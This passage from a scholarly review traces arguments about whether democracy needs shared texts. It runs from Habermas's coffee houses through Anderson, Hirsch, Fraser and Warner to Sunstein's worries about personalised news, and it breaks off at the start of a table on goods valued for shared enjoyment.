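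Habermas argues that the public sphere began when private people came together to discuss matters on which church and state had until then given the only authorised view. His chapter *Social Structures of the Public Sphere* describes where they met. The coachman of a merchant who traded with the Levant opened London's first coffee house in the mid-seventeenth century. Habermas says there were 3,000 by the first decade of the eighteenth, which is probably far too many, since a survey published in 1739 counted 551. Gentlemen, craftsmen and shopkeepers all went to the coffee houses, and their talk began with literature and soon extended to trade and politics. In France people met in salons, which rich women ran in their homes, and in Germany they met in learned table societies.

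Habermas finds three norms in all these places. First, people set status aside, so that a better argument could prevail over a speaker of higher rank. Second, they could question anything of common concern, including works that only priests or courtiers had interpreted before. This became possible when printers and theatres began to sell culture, because anyone who had paid for a book could form a view of it. Third, the public was open in principle to everyone. A particular group might be small and select, but its members saw themselves as part of a larger public of all who could read, listen or watch, and they could not keep the subject to themselves.

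Habermas concedes that nobody fully lived up to these norms. The coffee houses admitted only men, and some of the women whose husbands spent every evening there campaigned against them without success. More than half the English population lived on the edge of subsistence, and most of the poor could neither read nor afford books. He defends the ideal by saying that "if not realized, it was at least consequential", because people could now hold the public to a standard that it professed. He also admits in his preface that he leaves aside the "plebeian" public of the poor and uneducated, which he traces through the Chartists, who campaigned for workingmen's votes in Victorian Britain. Nancy Fraser later objected that this omission distorted the whole theory.

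Periodicals connected the coffee houses. Joseph Addison and Richard Steele started the *Tatler* in 1709 and then the *Spectator*. Historians call such papers moral weeklies, and their short essays dealt with gambling, pedantry, schools for the poor and good manners. Customers read the essays, argued about them and wrote to the editors, who printed a selection of the letters every week. At Button's Coffee House, readers posted their letters through the jaws of a carved lion's head. Habermas describes this as one discussion that passed from speech into print and back into speech. The weeklies were common texts, and each group of customers knew that others were reading them too. Unlike readers of most later common texts, these customers could also expect to see an answer in print.

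### From debate to consumption

Habermas dates the decline from the middle of the nineteenth century and blames the market that had made the public possible. In the eighteenth century, he says, people paid for the book or the concert but not for the conversation about it. The market distributed works without determining what was in them. This changed when advertising began to pay for newspapers in the 1830s. A publisher who sells space to advertisers wants as many readers as possible, and the early American penny papers attracted them partly by leaving out politics. By the end of the century publishers were hiring editors to follow their instructions. News agencies supplied many papers with the same reports, and small papers printed from shared plates.

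Producers also made the content easier. Habermas approves of cheap editions that make difficult books more affordable, but he objects when publishers make the works themselves less difficult, because people then enjoy them without learning anything that would help them with the next one. Radio and television also leave the audience less room to respond. A reader can put the page down and think of an objection, while a broadcast carries on, and Habermas sums up the listener's position as "Don't talk back!" Broadcasters even sell discussion itself, as panels of professionals who debate in the audience's place. Meanwhile, parties, business associations and ministries settle policy among themselves, then seek the public's approval through public relations, a craft that American companies developed to win goodwill.

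In Habermas's account, the peak of common viewing was therefore a low point of the public sphere. Millions might see the same programme on the same evening, but public communication had broken up into "acts of individuated reception, however uniform in mode". Later writers often cite Habermas when they regret the passing of mass audiences, which makes this part of his theory easy to miss. He located the decline in what audiences did with a programme, and he did not think its reach or uniformity made up for that.

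Habermas's evidence is weaker than his argument. He reports that more than a third of potential readers in West Germany read no books, and that the use of magazines, radio and television rose with income and schooling. The second finding counts against the idea that educated people were still debating while only the uneducated consumed. But figures on what people read and watch don't show what they said about it afterwards. The American sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld had argued in 1955 that people take much of their view of the media from talk with acquaintances. Habermas acknowledged that such talk went on at home and at work, but classed it as an exchange of tastes, cut off from any wider argument. That distinction is reasonable, but he did not show that most talk about television was only an exchange of tastes. In 1992 he conceded that his story of a debating public turning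 into a consuming one had been too simple, and that he had underrated the critical abilities of mass audiences.

Habermas's book also idealises the earlier half of the story. Goode concedes in *Excavations* that it may not always satisfy professional historians, but he still finds it the richest of Habermas's works for political thought.

### Whether Habermas shows that common texts are necessary

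If television could give a whole country common texts without creating a debating public, then common texts are not enough to create one, though they might still be necessary. Habermas's best evidence that they are necessary is his remark that London in 1709 had so many coffee houses, with so many regulars, that only a journal could keep their circles in contact. He also says that everyone who read at all had read Samuel Richardson's novel *Pamela*, which suggests a public held together by a few famous works.

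Other parts of the book, however, describe publics with many competing publications. According to the chapter on the *Political Functions of the Public Sphere*, people in clubs, coffee houses and streets in the reign of Queen Anne discussed Daniel Defoe's *Review*, John Tutchin's *Observator* and Jonathan Swift's *Examiner*, which took different sides. In Paris, more than 450 clubs and 200 journals appeared between February and May 1789, as almost every minor politician founded a club and every other one a journal. Nobody could have read all the journals, but Habermas takes this profusion as a model of a press that belongs to a debating public.

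He also borrows a definition of a public from the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, which does not mention shared reading. Mills sets four conditions. Nearly as many people express opinions as receive them, people can answer any opinion at once and to some effect, their discussion can lead to action, even against the authorities, and the authorities do not penetrate the public and direct it. A town meeting might meet all four conditions even if no two people there had read the same thing. A national broadcast fails the first two, however many people watch it.

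The London example shows that separate circles of talkers need some connection, or each will know only its own arguments. A single journal can connect them, but so could several journals with overlapping readers, or customers who carried arguments from one coffee house to another. Habermas says that contact was possible only through a journal, but he does not consider these alternatives, and his own examples from politics suggest that they worked.

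Like Kant, Habermas needs works that anyone could consult, though his third norm does not require everyone to read the same ones. He quotes La Font, a French critic of the 1740s, who said that a painting on exhibition is like a printed book because anyone has the right to judge it. People can exercise that right only if they have access to the work itself, so that when two critics disagree about a painting, a third person can go and look at it.

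Habermas hoped to revive the public through parties and associations, whose members would argue among themselves and then, through the press, with other organisations and the state. He did not propose giving people more to read or watch in common. Fragmentation hardly troubled him in 1962, but it was one of his main worries by the time he wrote about digital media in 2022.

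## 1983 to 2002: Whose texts were common

In 1962 Habermas mostly asked what audiences did with the works they shared, but from the 1980s onwards writers on the subject asked whose works these were. A text that a whole country knows has to be in a particular language, and somebody has to choose to print, teach or broadcast it. Benedict Anderson, a scholar of South-East Asian politics, described how printers raised a few dialects into national languages at the expense of the rest. E. D. Hirsch, an American professor of English, wanted schools to teach every child what educated people already knew. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser argued that subordinate groups need publics of their own, and the literary scholar Michael Warner asked what turns scattered readers into a public.

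### Anderson on newspapers and nations

Anderson (1983), in *Imagined Communities*, asks how people come to feel that they belong with millions of strangers. He points out that an American will never learn the names of more than a handful of the other 240 million or so and has no idea what they are doing at any moment, yet is quite sure that they are all getting on with their lives. Anderson regards nationality as a cultural artefact that people created towards the end of the eighteenth century, and he thinks the novel and the newspaper gave them the means to picture it.

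A typical novel might show a man quarrelling with his wife while his mistress is with her lover. The two men never meet, but the reader watches both on the same evening and assumes that they belong to one society. *Noli Me Tangere* (1887), by the Filipino nationalist José Rizal, opens with a dinner party that people all over Manila are discussing, though most of them do not know one another. The narrator has forgotten the house number, so he offers to describe the house so that readers may still recognise it, which places characters, author and readers in the same city.

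Anderson thinks people read a newspaper much as they read a novel, although it has no plot. His sample front page of the New York Times has Soviet dissidents, a famine in Mali, a murder and a rare fossil from Zimbabwe. Little connects these events apart from the date. If Mali drops out of the news after two days, readers assume the country is still there. Because the paper is out of date by the next morning, nearly everyone who buys it reads it within the same few hours. Anderson calls this a "mass ceremony", and recalls Hegel's remark that newspapers serve modern man in place of morning prayers. Each reader performs it silently and alone, but he knows that many others are doing the same, and he sees copies of his own paper on the subway and at the barber's.

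Tarde had noticed this awareness of other readers in 1901. Anderson adds the claim that it produces the nation, but he leaves out the conversation that mattered so much to Tarde. Nobody in Anderson's ceremony has to say anything. His argument therefore only partly supports the view that democracy needs common texts, because the subjects of a dictatorship with one state newspaper could perform the same ceremony every morning and feel like a nation.

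He also infers what readers felt from the form of what they read, with little testimony from them. These readers were a minority, since the average print run of an eighteenth-century book was under 2,000 copies and Rizal wrote in Spanish, the common language of the colony's elites. The people who first pictured these nations therefore did so on behalf of many who could not read about them. According to *The Influence of Benedict Anderson*, some scholars now quote the phrase "imagined community" in place of analysis.

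### How printers chose the language

Anderson traces national languages to early publishers' pursuit of sales. Their first customers were the few people across Europe who read Latin, a market that took about 150 years to saturate. Far more people knew only their own language, but they spoke so many dialects that printing for each one separately would have been a very small business. Printers therefore combined related dialects into a few printed languages. People who could barely understand each other's speech could now read the same page, and they gradually became aware of the many others who could read it and of those who could not.

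People whose dialects were close to the printed form had an advantage over those whose dialects were not. North-western German became Platt Deutsch, which people mostly spoke and rarely printed, and which therefore counted as inferior German. Anderson thinks that nobody planned this at first, but that governments later copied it deliberately. When he wrote, the Thai government was discouraging missionaries from giving the hill peoples writing systems and publications of their own, although it hardly cared what they spoke. A common text may therefore favour readers who grew up speaking something like its language, even before anyone has decided what it should say.

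Anderson admits that a shared printed language does not by itself produce a nation. The former Spanish colonies in America shared a language but became many republics, while in some African states only a tiny part of the population uses the national language. He explains the American case partly by newspapers. Colonial gazettes reported the ships, prices, appointments and society weddings of their own province, so readers in Caracas and Mexico City pictured different communities even though they all read Spanish.

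### Hirsch on what readers need to know

Hirsch (1987) takes the national language for granted and asks what else a person needs to read it. *The Essential Elements of Literacy*, an extract from his best-selling book *Cultural Literacy*, describes an experiment in Harvard Square. A researcher with a Boston newspaper under his arm asked passers-by the way to Central Square, and they answered with something like "First stop on the subway" without slowing down. The next day he told people he was from out of town, and they explained where to find the entrance, how to buy a token, which platform to use and what the sign at the station would say.

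The passers-by were estimating what a stranger already knew and leaving that out. A journalist has to do the same, but with a single estimate for all readers. A reporter who mentions "the Brown decision" without explaining it assumes that readers know about the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools. Hirsch calls this assumed knowledge "cultural literacy". It lies between what everybody knows, such as which side of the road to drive on, and what only specialists know.

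This knowledge can be vague. Hirsch's example is *1066 and All That*, a comic history of England that gets its facts slightly wrong. Britons found it funny because they remembered enough from school to see that it was wrong about what Ethelred the Unready was unready for, though they could not have given the right answer. So Hirsch's argument requires shared facts rather than shared reading, since a person can know that Scrooge is a miser without opening Dickens. It also requires something like common knowledge of those facts, because the reporter relies on readers to know about the Brown decision and readers know that the reporter is relying on them.

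Hirsch believed that this stock was shrinking. Out of a roughly constant pool, 56% more American students scored above 600 on the verbal part of the SAT, the college entrance test, in 1972 than in 1984. Preliminary tests in the mid-1980s suggested that two-thirds of 17-year-olds could not place the Civil War in the second half of the nineteenth century. He blamed the schools. Some 16,000 independent districts ran them, and pupils chose from so many courses that two graduates of one school might have studied quite different things. The figures show two declines at about the same time, but not that one caused the other.

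### The baseball experiment

There is better evidence that background knowledge helps people understand a text. Hirsch cites a study in which matched groups of readers in India and the United States read two letters, one about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding. Each group read the letter about a wedding in its own country faster and more accurately.

Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, separated knowledge from reading skill. They gave a baseball quiz to all 624 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils at a Wisconsin middle school, and teachers read the questions aloud so that weak readers would not lose marks. The researchers then chose 64 of these pupils, in four groups of 16. Good readers had scored above the 70th percentile on a comprehension test and poor readers below the 30th, and the same cut-offs defined high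 and low knowledge of baseball.

Each pupil silently read, in five parts, a 625-word account of half an inning between the Milwaukee Brewers and the Detroit Tigers. After each part the pupil acted out the play with wooden figures on a model field and then described it aloud. Afterwards the examiner chatted about school to clear the pupil's short-term memory, and then asked for a summary. The table gives the average scores that Recht and Leslie reported. An "idea" is a verb with its noun, and the passage contained 197.

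| Group | Correct moves (of 40) | Ideas retold (of 197) | Ideas in the summary (of 197) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers who knew baseball | 31.4 | 131.5 | 35.3 |
| Poor readers who knew baseball | 27.5 | 113.8 | 30.4 |
| Good readers who knew little baseball | 18.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 |
| Poor readers who knew little baseball | 13.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 |

Poor readers who knew baseball did far better than good readers who did not. Knowledge made a statistically significant difference on every measure, while the overall difference between good and poor readers fell a little short of significance. Reading skill may still have mattered, though people sometimes conclude from this that it did not. With equal knowledge, the good readers scored higher on all three measures in the table, and groups of 16 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. The design also made the reading easier, since the poor readers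 had adequate vocabularies, the passage was at about fifth-grade level, and the examiner helped with unfamiliar words. The researchers did not assign the knowledge, and children who know a lot about baseball presumably like it and may have read more attentively for that reason.

The reading researcher Timothy Shanahan, in Shanahan on Literacy, gives the safer description, that reading ability contributed less than knowledge did. *Some context on context* (Seidenberg Reading, 2020) connects the stronger version, that knowledge makes up for lack of skill, with a theory that readers largely guess their way through a text and need not read it closely.

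The experiment shows that people understand a passage about baseball better if they know about baseball, but not that everyone needs the same knowledge. If half a country knew baseball and the other half opera, each half could read well about its own subject. Hirsch's argument also requires that there are some texts all citizens have to understand, and that the people who write them assume a single body of knowledge. This is plausible for a newspaper's front page or a ballot paper.

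It also makes the need for common knowledge depend on the existence of common texts. The tourist in Harvard Square knew very little about Boston, but the people he asked could fit their directions to him, so he could follow them. Software that writes for one reader can do this too, but a newspaper cannot do it for each of its readers. But Hirsch says that when strangers share little knowledge, their communication has to be long and fairly rudimentary. That would make it hard to conduct a complicated argument about tax.

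### The dispute over the canon

*Cultural Literacy* ended with a list of about 5,000 items that educated Americans were supposed to recognise, including "1776", John Brown, "nose to the grindstone" and DNA. The list appeared during a dispute in American universities over the literary canon, the works that teachers think everyone should study. In 1988 Stanford replaced a compulsory course with a fixed core of Western classics after students and teachers complained that it neglected women and non-white writers.

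The critics argued that merit alone does not make a work a classic, because publishers, literary critics and teachers also have to keep choosing it. For most of American history those people were nearly all white men with money, and several Southern states had made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Calling the result "our national culture" therefore presents one group's selection as everyone's inheritance. A child who rarely finds people like herself in it, or finds them only as others described them, may conclude that it belongs to somebody else. The literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith added that Americans belong to many communities at once, such as those of region, religion and trade, and share different knowledge with each, so there may be no single national culture to list.

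Hirsch acknowledged the charge that traditional materials were class-bound, racist, sexist and excessively Western. He replied that keeping them out of school in the name of progress helps preserve the existing order, because middle-class children pick up this knowledge at home, while poor children get it at school or not at all. In a press profile, *Are We a Nation of Cultural Illiterates?*, he says teaching it is "the only way to include people in the club who have been excluded". The Core Knowledge Foundation, which he set up to promote a common curriculum, quotes him as saying his aim was "to universalize elite culture". He saw literate culture as everyone's second culture, added to the one they were born into. He also borrowed the sociologist Orlando Patterson's point that mainstream culture belongs to no single group and keeps taking in new elements and dropping old ones.

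He turned to history for evidence that schools can do this. *Restoring Cultural Literacy in the Early Grades* (1987) describes schools in Perpignan that taught French to children whose parents spoke only Catalan, could not read, and opposed the teaching. Schools in Wales and Brittany had similar success with English and French. He is right that these schools overcame the influence of the home. But Catalan, Welsh and Breton are among the languages that lost standing as national languages spread, and a critic could cite the same schools as evidence of what is lost in creating a common culture.

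Hirsch also argues that American schools turned the children of illiterate parents into literate adults until the 1940s, when followers of Dewey replaced the traditional textbooks with "child-centred" ones. He thinks this explains why a 1966 government report by the sociologist James Coleman found that family background mattered more than school. Comparing the two periods is shaky, because only about half of American teenagers finished high school in 1940, so graduates then were a more select group. According to Education Next's *Equal Knowledge*, he later cited international tests in which Finland, Canada, Ireland, Japan and Korea combined the highest scores with the smallest gaps between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils. Those countries differ from the United States in many other ways, and Canada has no national curriculum.

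His practical point still holds despite these doubts. As long as employers, officials and newspapers assume this knowledge, a child without it is at a disadvantage, whatever one thinks of how it came to be valued. He is less convincing on who should write the list. He distrusts lists based on word frequency, because the largest count then available used texts from 1961 and would have made Khrushchev the first surname to learn after Washington. He would rather ask literate adults. But he defines literate people as those who already have the knowledge, so their list will tend to reproduce it, and Patterson's new elements have to come from somewhere else.

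### Fraser on several publics

Fraser's theory explains how new elements get in. In *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, Fraser (1990) accepts that critics of modern democracy need Habermas's idea of a public sphere. But she disputes four assumptions in the eighteenth-century version he described: that people can debate as if they were equals when they are not, that a single public is always better than several, that debate should concern the common good and exclude private matters, and that a working public sphere needs a sharp separation between civil society and the state.

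Customers in Habermas's coffee houses were supposed to set rank aside. Fraser replies that ignoring inequality does not remove it and usually helps those on top. In mixed meetings, men interrupt women more than women interrupt men, and they take more and longer turns. One class's way of speaking also tends to be treated as the reasonable one. She concludes that debate among equals requires rough social equality, so on her view Hirsch's well-taught child would still join an unequal conversation.

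Fraser bases her objection to excluding private matters on the history of domestic violence. Until feminists campaigned about it, most people thought it was a problem between a fairly small number of couples. If debaters had ruled out private topics in advance, nobody could have shown that this one concerned everybody. She similarly objects to insisting on the common good, since weaker participants may need to discover that a "we" does not include them. She calls a parliament a strong public because it makes binding decisions as well as forming opinions, whereas newspaper readers or club members are weak publics that only form opinions. She regards parliamentary government as an advance, even though it blurs the line between the public and the state.

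Her case against a single public builds on her argument about equality. In a stratified society, one whose basic institutions put some groups above others, dominant groups will have the advantage in any debate that includes everyone. If that is the only debate, subordinate groups have nowhere to discuss among themselves what they need and how to get it. This makes it harder for them to put their interests into words and to notice when somebody else's "we" has absorbed them. Several competing publics therefore come closer than one to letting everyone take part as equals, though no arrangement fully achieves this while the inequality lasts.

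Fraser calls the alternative arenas subaltern counterpublics. She draws on the historian Mary Ryan, who found that nineteenth-century American women, though they lacked the vote, entered public life through reform societies, workers' protests and street parades. Her main example is late twentieth-century American feminism, with its journals, bookshops, conferences and festivals. Women there invented terms such as "sexism", "sexual harassment" and "date rape", then used them in arguments with the wider public. Educated Americans can now be expected to know these terms, but Hirsch's list could record such a change only after it had happened.

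Fraser acknowledges that some counterpublics are undemocratic and that even the better ones may exclude people. She thinks they are valuable because they both let members withdraw and regroup and train them to campaign among wider publics. She says that a counterpublic is by definition not an enclave, because anyone who speaks as a member of a public hopes to reach an ever wider audience. But a group could still talk only to itself for thirty years, even though it would not meet her definition.

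She gives a different reason for wanting several publics in societies that are equal but culturally diverse. These societies would have no subordinate groups needing shelter from domination. But people also form and express their identities in public, through idiom and style, and no arena is neutral between styles. With only one public, everyone would have to adopt the manners of whichever culture had shaped it before they could join in. Such a society would therefore need many publics, and at least one more in which members of different groups discuss policies that affect them all.

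Fraser treats it as an empirical question whether members of different publics would have enough in common to persuade one another, and she is hopeful. People belong to more than one public, their identities overlap, and they can gain "multi-cultural literacy" through practice. She and Hirsch both think that strangers need some knowledge of each other's references, but Hirsch wants schools to teach a single set beforehand, while she expects people to learn several by talking.

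The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose work on women in meetings Fraser had used, reports in *The Long Life of Nancy Fraser's "Rethinking the Public Sphere"* (2017) that Fraser's main points are now established in deliberative theory, both her move from one public sphere to many competing publics and her attention to inequality.

### Habermas's revision

Habermas answered his critics in the 1992 volume that also contained Fraser's essay. He now thought it wrong to speak of the public in the singular, because the bourgeois public had faced rivals from the beginning, and he admitted that he had underrated the culture of the common people. He also accepted that the exclusion of women had shaped the public sphere itself, since that sphere depended on private households where women did the work. But he still defended the ideal of the public sphere as a standard that excluded people could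 use to criticise the existing one, as the labour and women's movements did. Fraser largely agrees, remarking in a note that critics could not object to the imperfect public sphere without the ideal.

*Between Facts and Norms*, which came out in German the same year, describes the public sphere as a network of overlapping publics, from talk in cafés and on the street to the scattered readers and viewers of the mass media. Habermas adopts Fraser's distinction between weak and strong publics, with the weak ones raising problems that parliaments then decide. He holds that the smaller publics stay open to one another because they all use ordinary language. He compares them to fragments of one large text and says an interpreter can always build a bridge between them, though this does not show that many people do. On this theory, a democracy needs works and arguments that can pass from one public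 to another, but no particular work has to reach everyone.

### Warner on texts that circulate among strangers

Fraser and Habermas both assume that the meaning of "public" is clear. Warner (2002), in *Publics and Counterpublics*, concentrates on the kind of public that exists only through texts and their circulation, and gives seven conditions for it. He sets aside two familiar meanings of the word, the whole people of a country and a crowd gathered in one place.

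- A public organises itself through discourse. No state, church or membership list creates it.
- It relates strangers to one another, so it must include people whom the author could not have named.
- Its texts address each reader personally and impersonally at once.
- People join by paying attention, and for as long as they do. Someone who falls asleep at the ballet still belongs to its public, because turning up was enough.
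- It consists of texts that refer and reply to one another. Warner insists that "No single text can create a public".
- It acts at the pace at which its texts circulate. A daily paper is closer to politics than an academic journal is.
- It creates part of the world it describes, because each text is written for a certain kind of reader and succeeds only if such readers turn up.

Several of these conditions explain puzzles in earlier theories. Lippmann complained that no real person resembled the alert citizen whom politicians address, but Warner points out that Lippmann's own book addresses such a reader. An author has to write for an attentive public, and whoever pays attention becomes part of it. The *Spectator* had many buyers, but it also let them see other readers responding, because it printed readers' letters, mentioned its own popularity and reported how its fictional club had received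 earlier issues. Under Warner's fifth condition, a broadcast watched by a whole country would not make its viewers a public unless other people had spoken before it and could answer afterwards. A public needs many connected texts, but it doesn't need one that all its members have read.

Warner thinks Fraser's description of counterpublics misses what is distinctive about them. She describes people developing their own views of their interests and needs, who sound to him like Habermas's rational debaters with the word "oppositional" added. The readers of *Field and Stream*, an American hunting and fishing magazine, form a specialised public but not a counterpublic, because nothing about the magazine makes them feel at odds with the general public. Members of a counterpublic know that their way of speaking would provoke hostility elsewhere. A gay magazine addresses strangers, but its editors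 know that most people would not want to be seen reading it. By this test, Christian fundamentalists and some youth cultures also count, although their members may not be subordinate in any other respect. Warner describes the experience of belonging to a counterpublic better than Fraser does, but his account makes the term less useful for her purpose of identifying which publics make an unequal society fairer.

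Under his conditions, love letters, bills and office memos do not create a public, because the writer can name their readers and nobody expects them to circulate. Suppose a council writes to each household about closing the swimming pool and tells it how much tax it would save. The council could send ten thousand of these letters without addressing a public, because each is for a particular person. If the local paper prints one, or a resident reads hers out at the town hall and someone replies, a public can form around it. Benjamin Franklin addressed his autobiography to his son but later decided to publish it, and its public was then the strangers who read it.

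The recipient of such a letter also misses what Warner says we learn from public speech, that our private thoughts matter to others. We learn this, he says, because we take public speech as meant equally for us and for people we do not know. He contrasts this with a policeman shouting "Hey, you!" People turn round to see whether he means them, and if he does not, they become bystanders. A text fitted to one reader likewise makes everyone else a bystander. However accurate it is, other people cannot quote it, review it or argue with it unless the reader passes it on.

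Much of this follows from Warner's definition of a public, so it cannot show that people who read private texts are worse informed or worse citizens. They may belong to many publics through their other reading, and a private letter can report what people are arguing about in public. But if everyone read only such texts and kept them to themselves, there would be no public in Warner's sense for the letters to report on.

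## 1992 to 2001: The argument that choice divides the public

Warner thought that a public could do without a text that all its members have read. Ten years earlier, though, the media sociologists Daniel Dayan and Elihu Katz had studied broadcasts that did reach almost everybody at once. By 1996 Katz feared that once people had dozens of channels, these rare broadcasts would be the only viewing they still shared. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this worry into a theory of what free expression requires. With the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, he also explained why people want to watch what others are watching.

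### Programmes that everybody watched

Dayan and Katz (1992) examined about a dozen live broadcasts in *Media Events*, including President Kennedy's funeral, the Watergate hearings and the wedding of Prince Charles and Lady Diana. Somebody other than the broadcaster plans such an event and announces it in advance. Typically every channel drops its schedule to show it, and normally critical journalists speak with reverence. Viewers tell one another that they have to watch, invite friends round and prepare special food. The definition excludes Kennedy's assassination because nobody could prepare for it.

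The audience for such an event could reach 500 million people, and Dayan and Katz stressed that all of them knew how large it was. Tarde's newspaper reader had to assume that the other readers were there, but a viewer who found the same funeral on every channel had good evidence of what the neighbours were watching.

Dayan and Katz begin with the charge that such events are propaganda for the powerful. A critic would say that the royal wedding of 1981 drew attention away from the riots in London just before it. Dayan and Katz say it brought a pause in the street fighting in Brixton, and both descriptions could be true. They also take seriously a comparison with fascist rallies, which taught people to prefer displays of unity to parliamentary bickering. They report that 87% of Israelis watched the ceremonies that opened Holocaust Day, Memorial Day and Independence Day, and ask whether this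 longing for unity undermined Israel's parliament.

They think not, provided that ceremony does not become the whole of politics. In their view, people who disagree about a great deal still need some sense of belonging together. They also argue that independent broadcasters can refuse to show an event, that the public can ignore it, and that some events, such as presidential debates, display disagreement. The point about broadcasters is weak because, as they define these events, journalists have stopped criticising by the time the event goes on air. The Watergate hearings are a better defence. Millions of people heard the same witnesses and could reach different conclusions about them, which is roughly what Arendt wanted from a common world.

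### Too many channels

Every channel could show the same event only because there were few channels. Katz had been the first director of Israeli television, and for about 25 years most Israelis had one domestic channel. In 1996 he argued that the spread of channels was weakening the foundations of liberal democracy, because people no longer watched the same programmes or joined the same conversation about where their country was going. He thought television had almost ceased to be a shared public space, apart from occasional media events.

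James Curran, a British media historian, re-examined this argument in 1998 and thought it was exaggerated. Israel had gone from one channel to many within a few years, but Britain's four national channels still had about nine-tenths of all viewing in 1996. Curran's model of a democratic media system has a core of general channels surrounded by smaller media, which parties, campaigns and minorities use to address their own supporters. In this model, a new minority channel does no harm as long as the core keeps its audience. For some countries, then, Katz's claim worked better as a forecast than as a description, and researchers have since measured how far audiences did divide.

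Katz later amended his account of what remained, writing with Liebes in *'No More Peace!'* (Katz and Liebes, 2007) that ceremonies seemed to be losing their hold and that television now cleared its schedules for terrorism, disasters and war. They pointed to competing channels that were less willing to join together, falling trust in governments, and earlier events that had turned sour, such as the marriage of Charles and Diana. They relied on impressions rather than counts, and admitted that they could not tell whether major disasters had become more frequent. If they are right, people still watched events together after channels multiplied, but they shared more catastrophes and fewer of the planned occasions that Katz had valued.

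### The Daily Me

In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imagined a newspaper whose whole staff worked on an edition for one reader. The passage, preserved in Elon University's database of early predictions, describes a paper that mixes headlines with stories about the reader's acquaintances, the people she will see tomorrow and the places she is about to visit. He called it the Daily Me and guessed that she might pay much more for ten such pages than for a hundred ordinary ones. In another passage, which appears in Elon University's *Less Is More*, a software agent reads every newspaper, follows every broadcast and writes a personal summary, "printed in an edition of one".

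The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Internet and Engaged Citizenship* describes the passage on the Daily Me as brief but often quoted. People who quote it against Negroponte tend to omit what follows, where he says that on a Sunday afternoon the same reader may prefer the Daily Us, with a crossword, a humorous column and stories she never knew would interest her. He imagines a knob to turn personalisation up or down, and a slider that moves the political slant of the news from left to right.

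So Negroponte did not expect anyone to live entirely in the Daily Me. But the Daily Us, as he describes it, provides surprise, and two people can be surprised without reading anything in common. If software chooses each reader's Sunday surprises, one neighbour may discover an article on beekeeping and the other an article on Mali. Each reader also sets the level of personalisation alone, so she can ask for the general news but cannot tell whether anyone else did so that day.

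### Sunstein's two conditions

Sunstein took the Daily Me as his target in *Republic.com* (2001), and made the same argument more briefly in the essay *Democracy and the Internet* (2001). He asks readers to imagine that everyone can design their own supply of information completely. One person sees only football, another only news of New York, and a third only the opinions of fellow vegetarians. His case against this apparent utopia can be set out as follows:

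1. In a large and varied democracy, citizens must understand one another well enough to deal with common problems.
2. They therefore need *unchosen encounters* with topics and opinions that they would not have picked in advance, including some that irritate them.
3. They also need *common experiences*, and many or most citizens must have a range of these.
4. General-interest intermediaries, Sunstein's name for newspapers, magazines and broadcasters that put the same mixed content before a broad audience, provide both.
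5. People who can filter everything rely less on these intermediaries, and many of them choose what is already familiar.
6. Unlimited filtering therefore reduces both unchosen encounters and common experiences.
7. So a working system of free expression needs more than the absence of censorship and free individual choice.

Sunstein supports the premise about unchosen encounters by citing the US Supreme Court's view that the Constitution requires governments to keep streets and parks open to speakers, even if most passers-by would prefer quiet. Somebody walking to work may therefore run into a protest she would never have sought out. Sunstein thinks newspapers and television also create such encounters, as when a reader turns a page and finds a story about Somalia, or a viewer leaves the set on after her favourite programme. But any speaker may use the street, while an editor decides who gets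 into the newspaper, and Fraser's subordinate groups had good reason to care about that difference. Sunstein grants that the intermediaries were biased and did not deserve a monopoly.

Unchosen encounters and common experiences do not always go together. Software that sent each person random articles would provide many unchosen encounters but almost no common experiences, while football fans who all choose to watch the Super Bowl have a common experience without an unchosen encounter. A common experience may also do nothing for democracy. Jay Rosen, a professor of journalism who supported Sunstein in Boston Review, describes how Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's corrupt intelligence chief, bribed and threatened the national broadcasters. He wanted them to replace politics with game shows, soap operas and sport, though he could let the educated few who read newspapers have a fairly open debate.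 Rosen tells the story to show that a public sphere needs protection from commercial taste as well as from censors. It also shows that a dictator's circle may be quite content with common experiences. A popular soap opera would satisfy the demand for common experiences alone, but when Sunstein turns to remedies he adds a third requirement, that people should encounter substantive policy questions and a range of positions on them.

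The weakest premise is the one about what people do when they can filter. Sunstein says the loss of common experiences is "a simple matter of numbers", because three networks inevitably gave people more in common than hundreds of channels could. But people with hundreds of channels may still pick the same one. Jacobs, in *Different Media*, pointed out that Yahoo, AOL and MSN each reached more than 45% of the internet audience in March 2001. He thought their mixture of news, search and chat rooms made them very like general-interest intermediaries. His reply is incomplete, because two visitors to one site need not see the same page. The head of Excite, a rival site, claimed that about 43% of its users had personalised their pages.

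Sunstein preferred voluntary measures, such as links between magazines of opposing views, and denied that everyone should have to watch the same thing. He was not sure that any remedy would do more good than harm. Defenders of personal choice objected to the whole approach, arguing that editors had merely been choosing for everyone else.

### Talking only to people who agree

Sunstein thought separate reading would drive people's opinions apart through what psychologists call group polarisation. When like-minded people discuss a question, they usually finish with a more extreme version of the view they started with. This happens partly because most of the arguments they hear support that view, and partly because each person wants the group's approval and moves towards the position that seems to earn it. The shift is larger when members see themselves as sharing an identity.

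Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* reports an experiment that Sunstein and colleagues ran in Colorado. Liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs met separately to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and the researchers recorded each person's views anonymously before and after. The liberals and the conservatives both became more extreme on all three subjects and disagreed less among themselves. Before the discussion, some of the liberals had wanted to know what a climate agreement would cost the poor, and some of the conservatives had been open to civil unions. Sunstein found a similar pattern among federal appeal judges. The gap between the votes of Democratic and Republican appointees was 10% when they sat on mixed panels, and 30% when all the judges on a panel were appointees of one party.

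This evidence shows what happens when like-minded people talk together. It does not show how often people would sort themselves this way if nobody arranged it, or whether reading a like-minded newspaper alone makes someone more extreme. A more extreme view is not always a worse one, and Sunstein says the movements against slavery and for civil rights probably gained from the effect. Like Fraser, he wanted people with neglected views to have places to develop them, as long as they did not shut out everyone else for long.

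### Goods that are worth more when others enjoy them

*Solidarity in Consumption* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 2000) gives the theory behind Sunstein's demand for common experiences. It sorts goods by how their value to one person changes as other people enjoy them too.

| Kind of good | Value to one person as more people enjoy it | Example |
|---|---|---|
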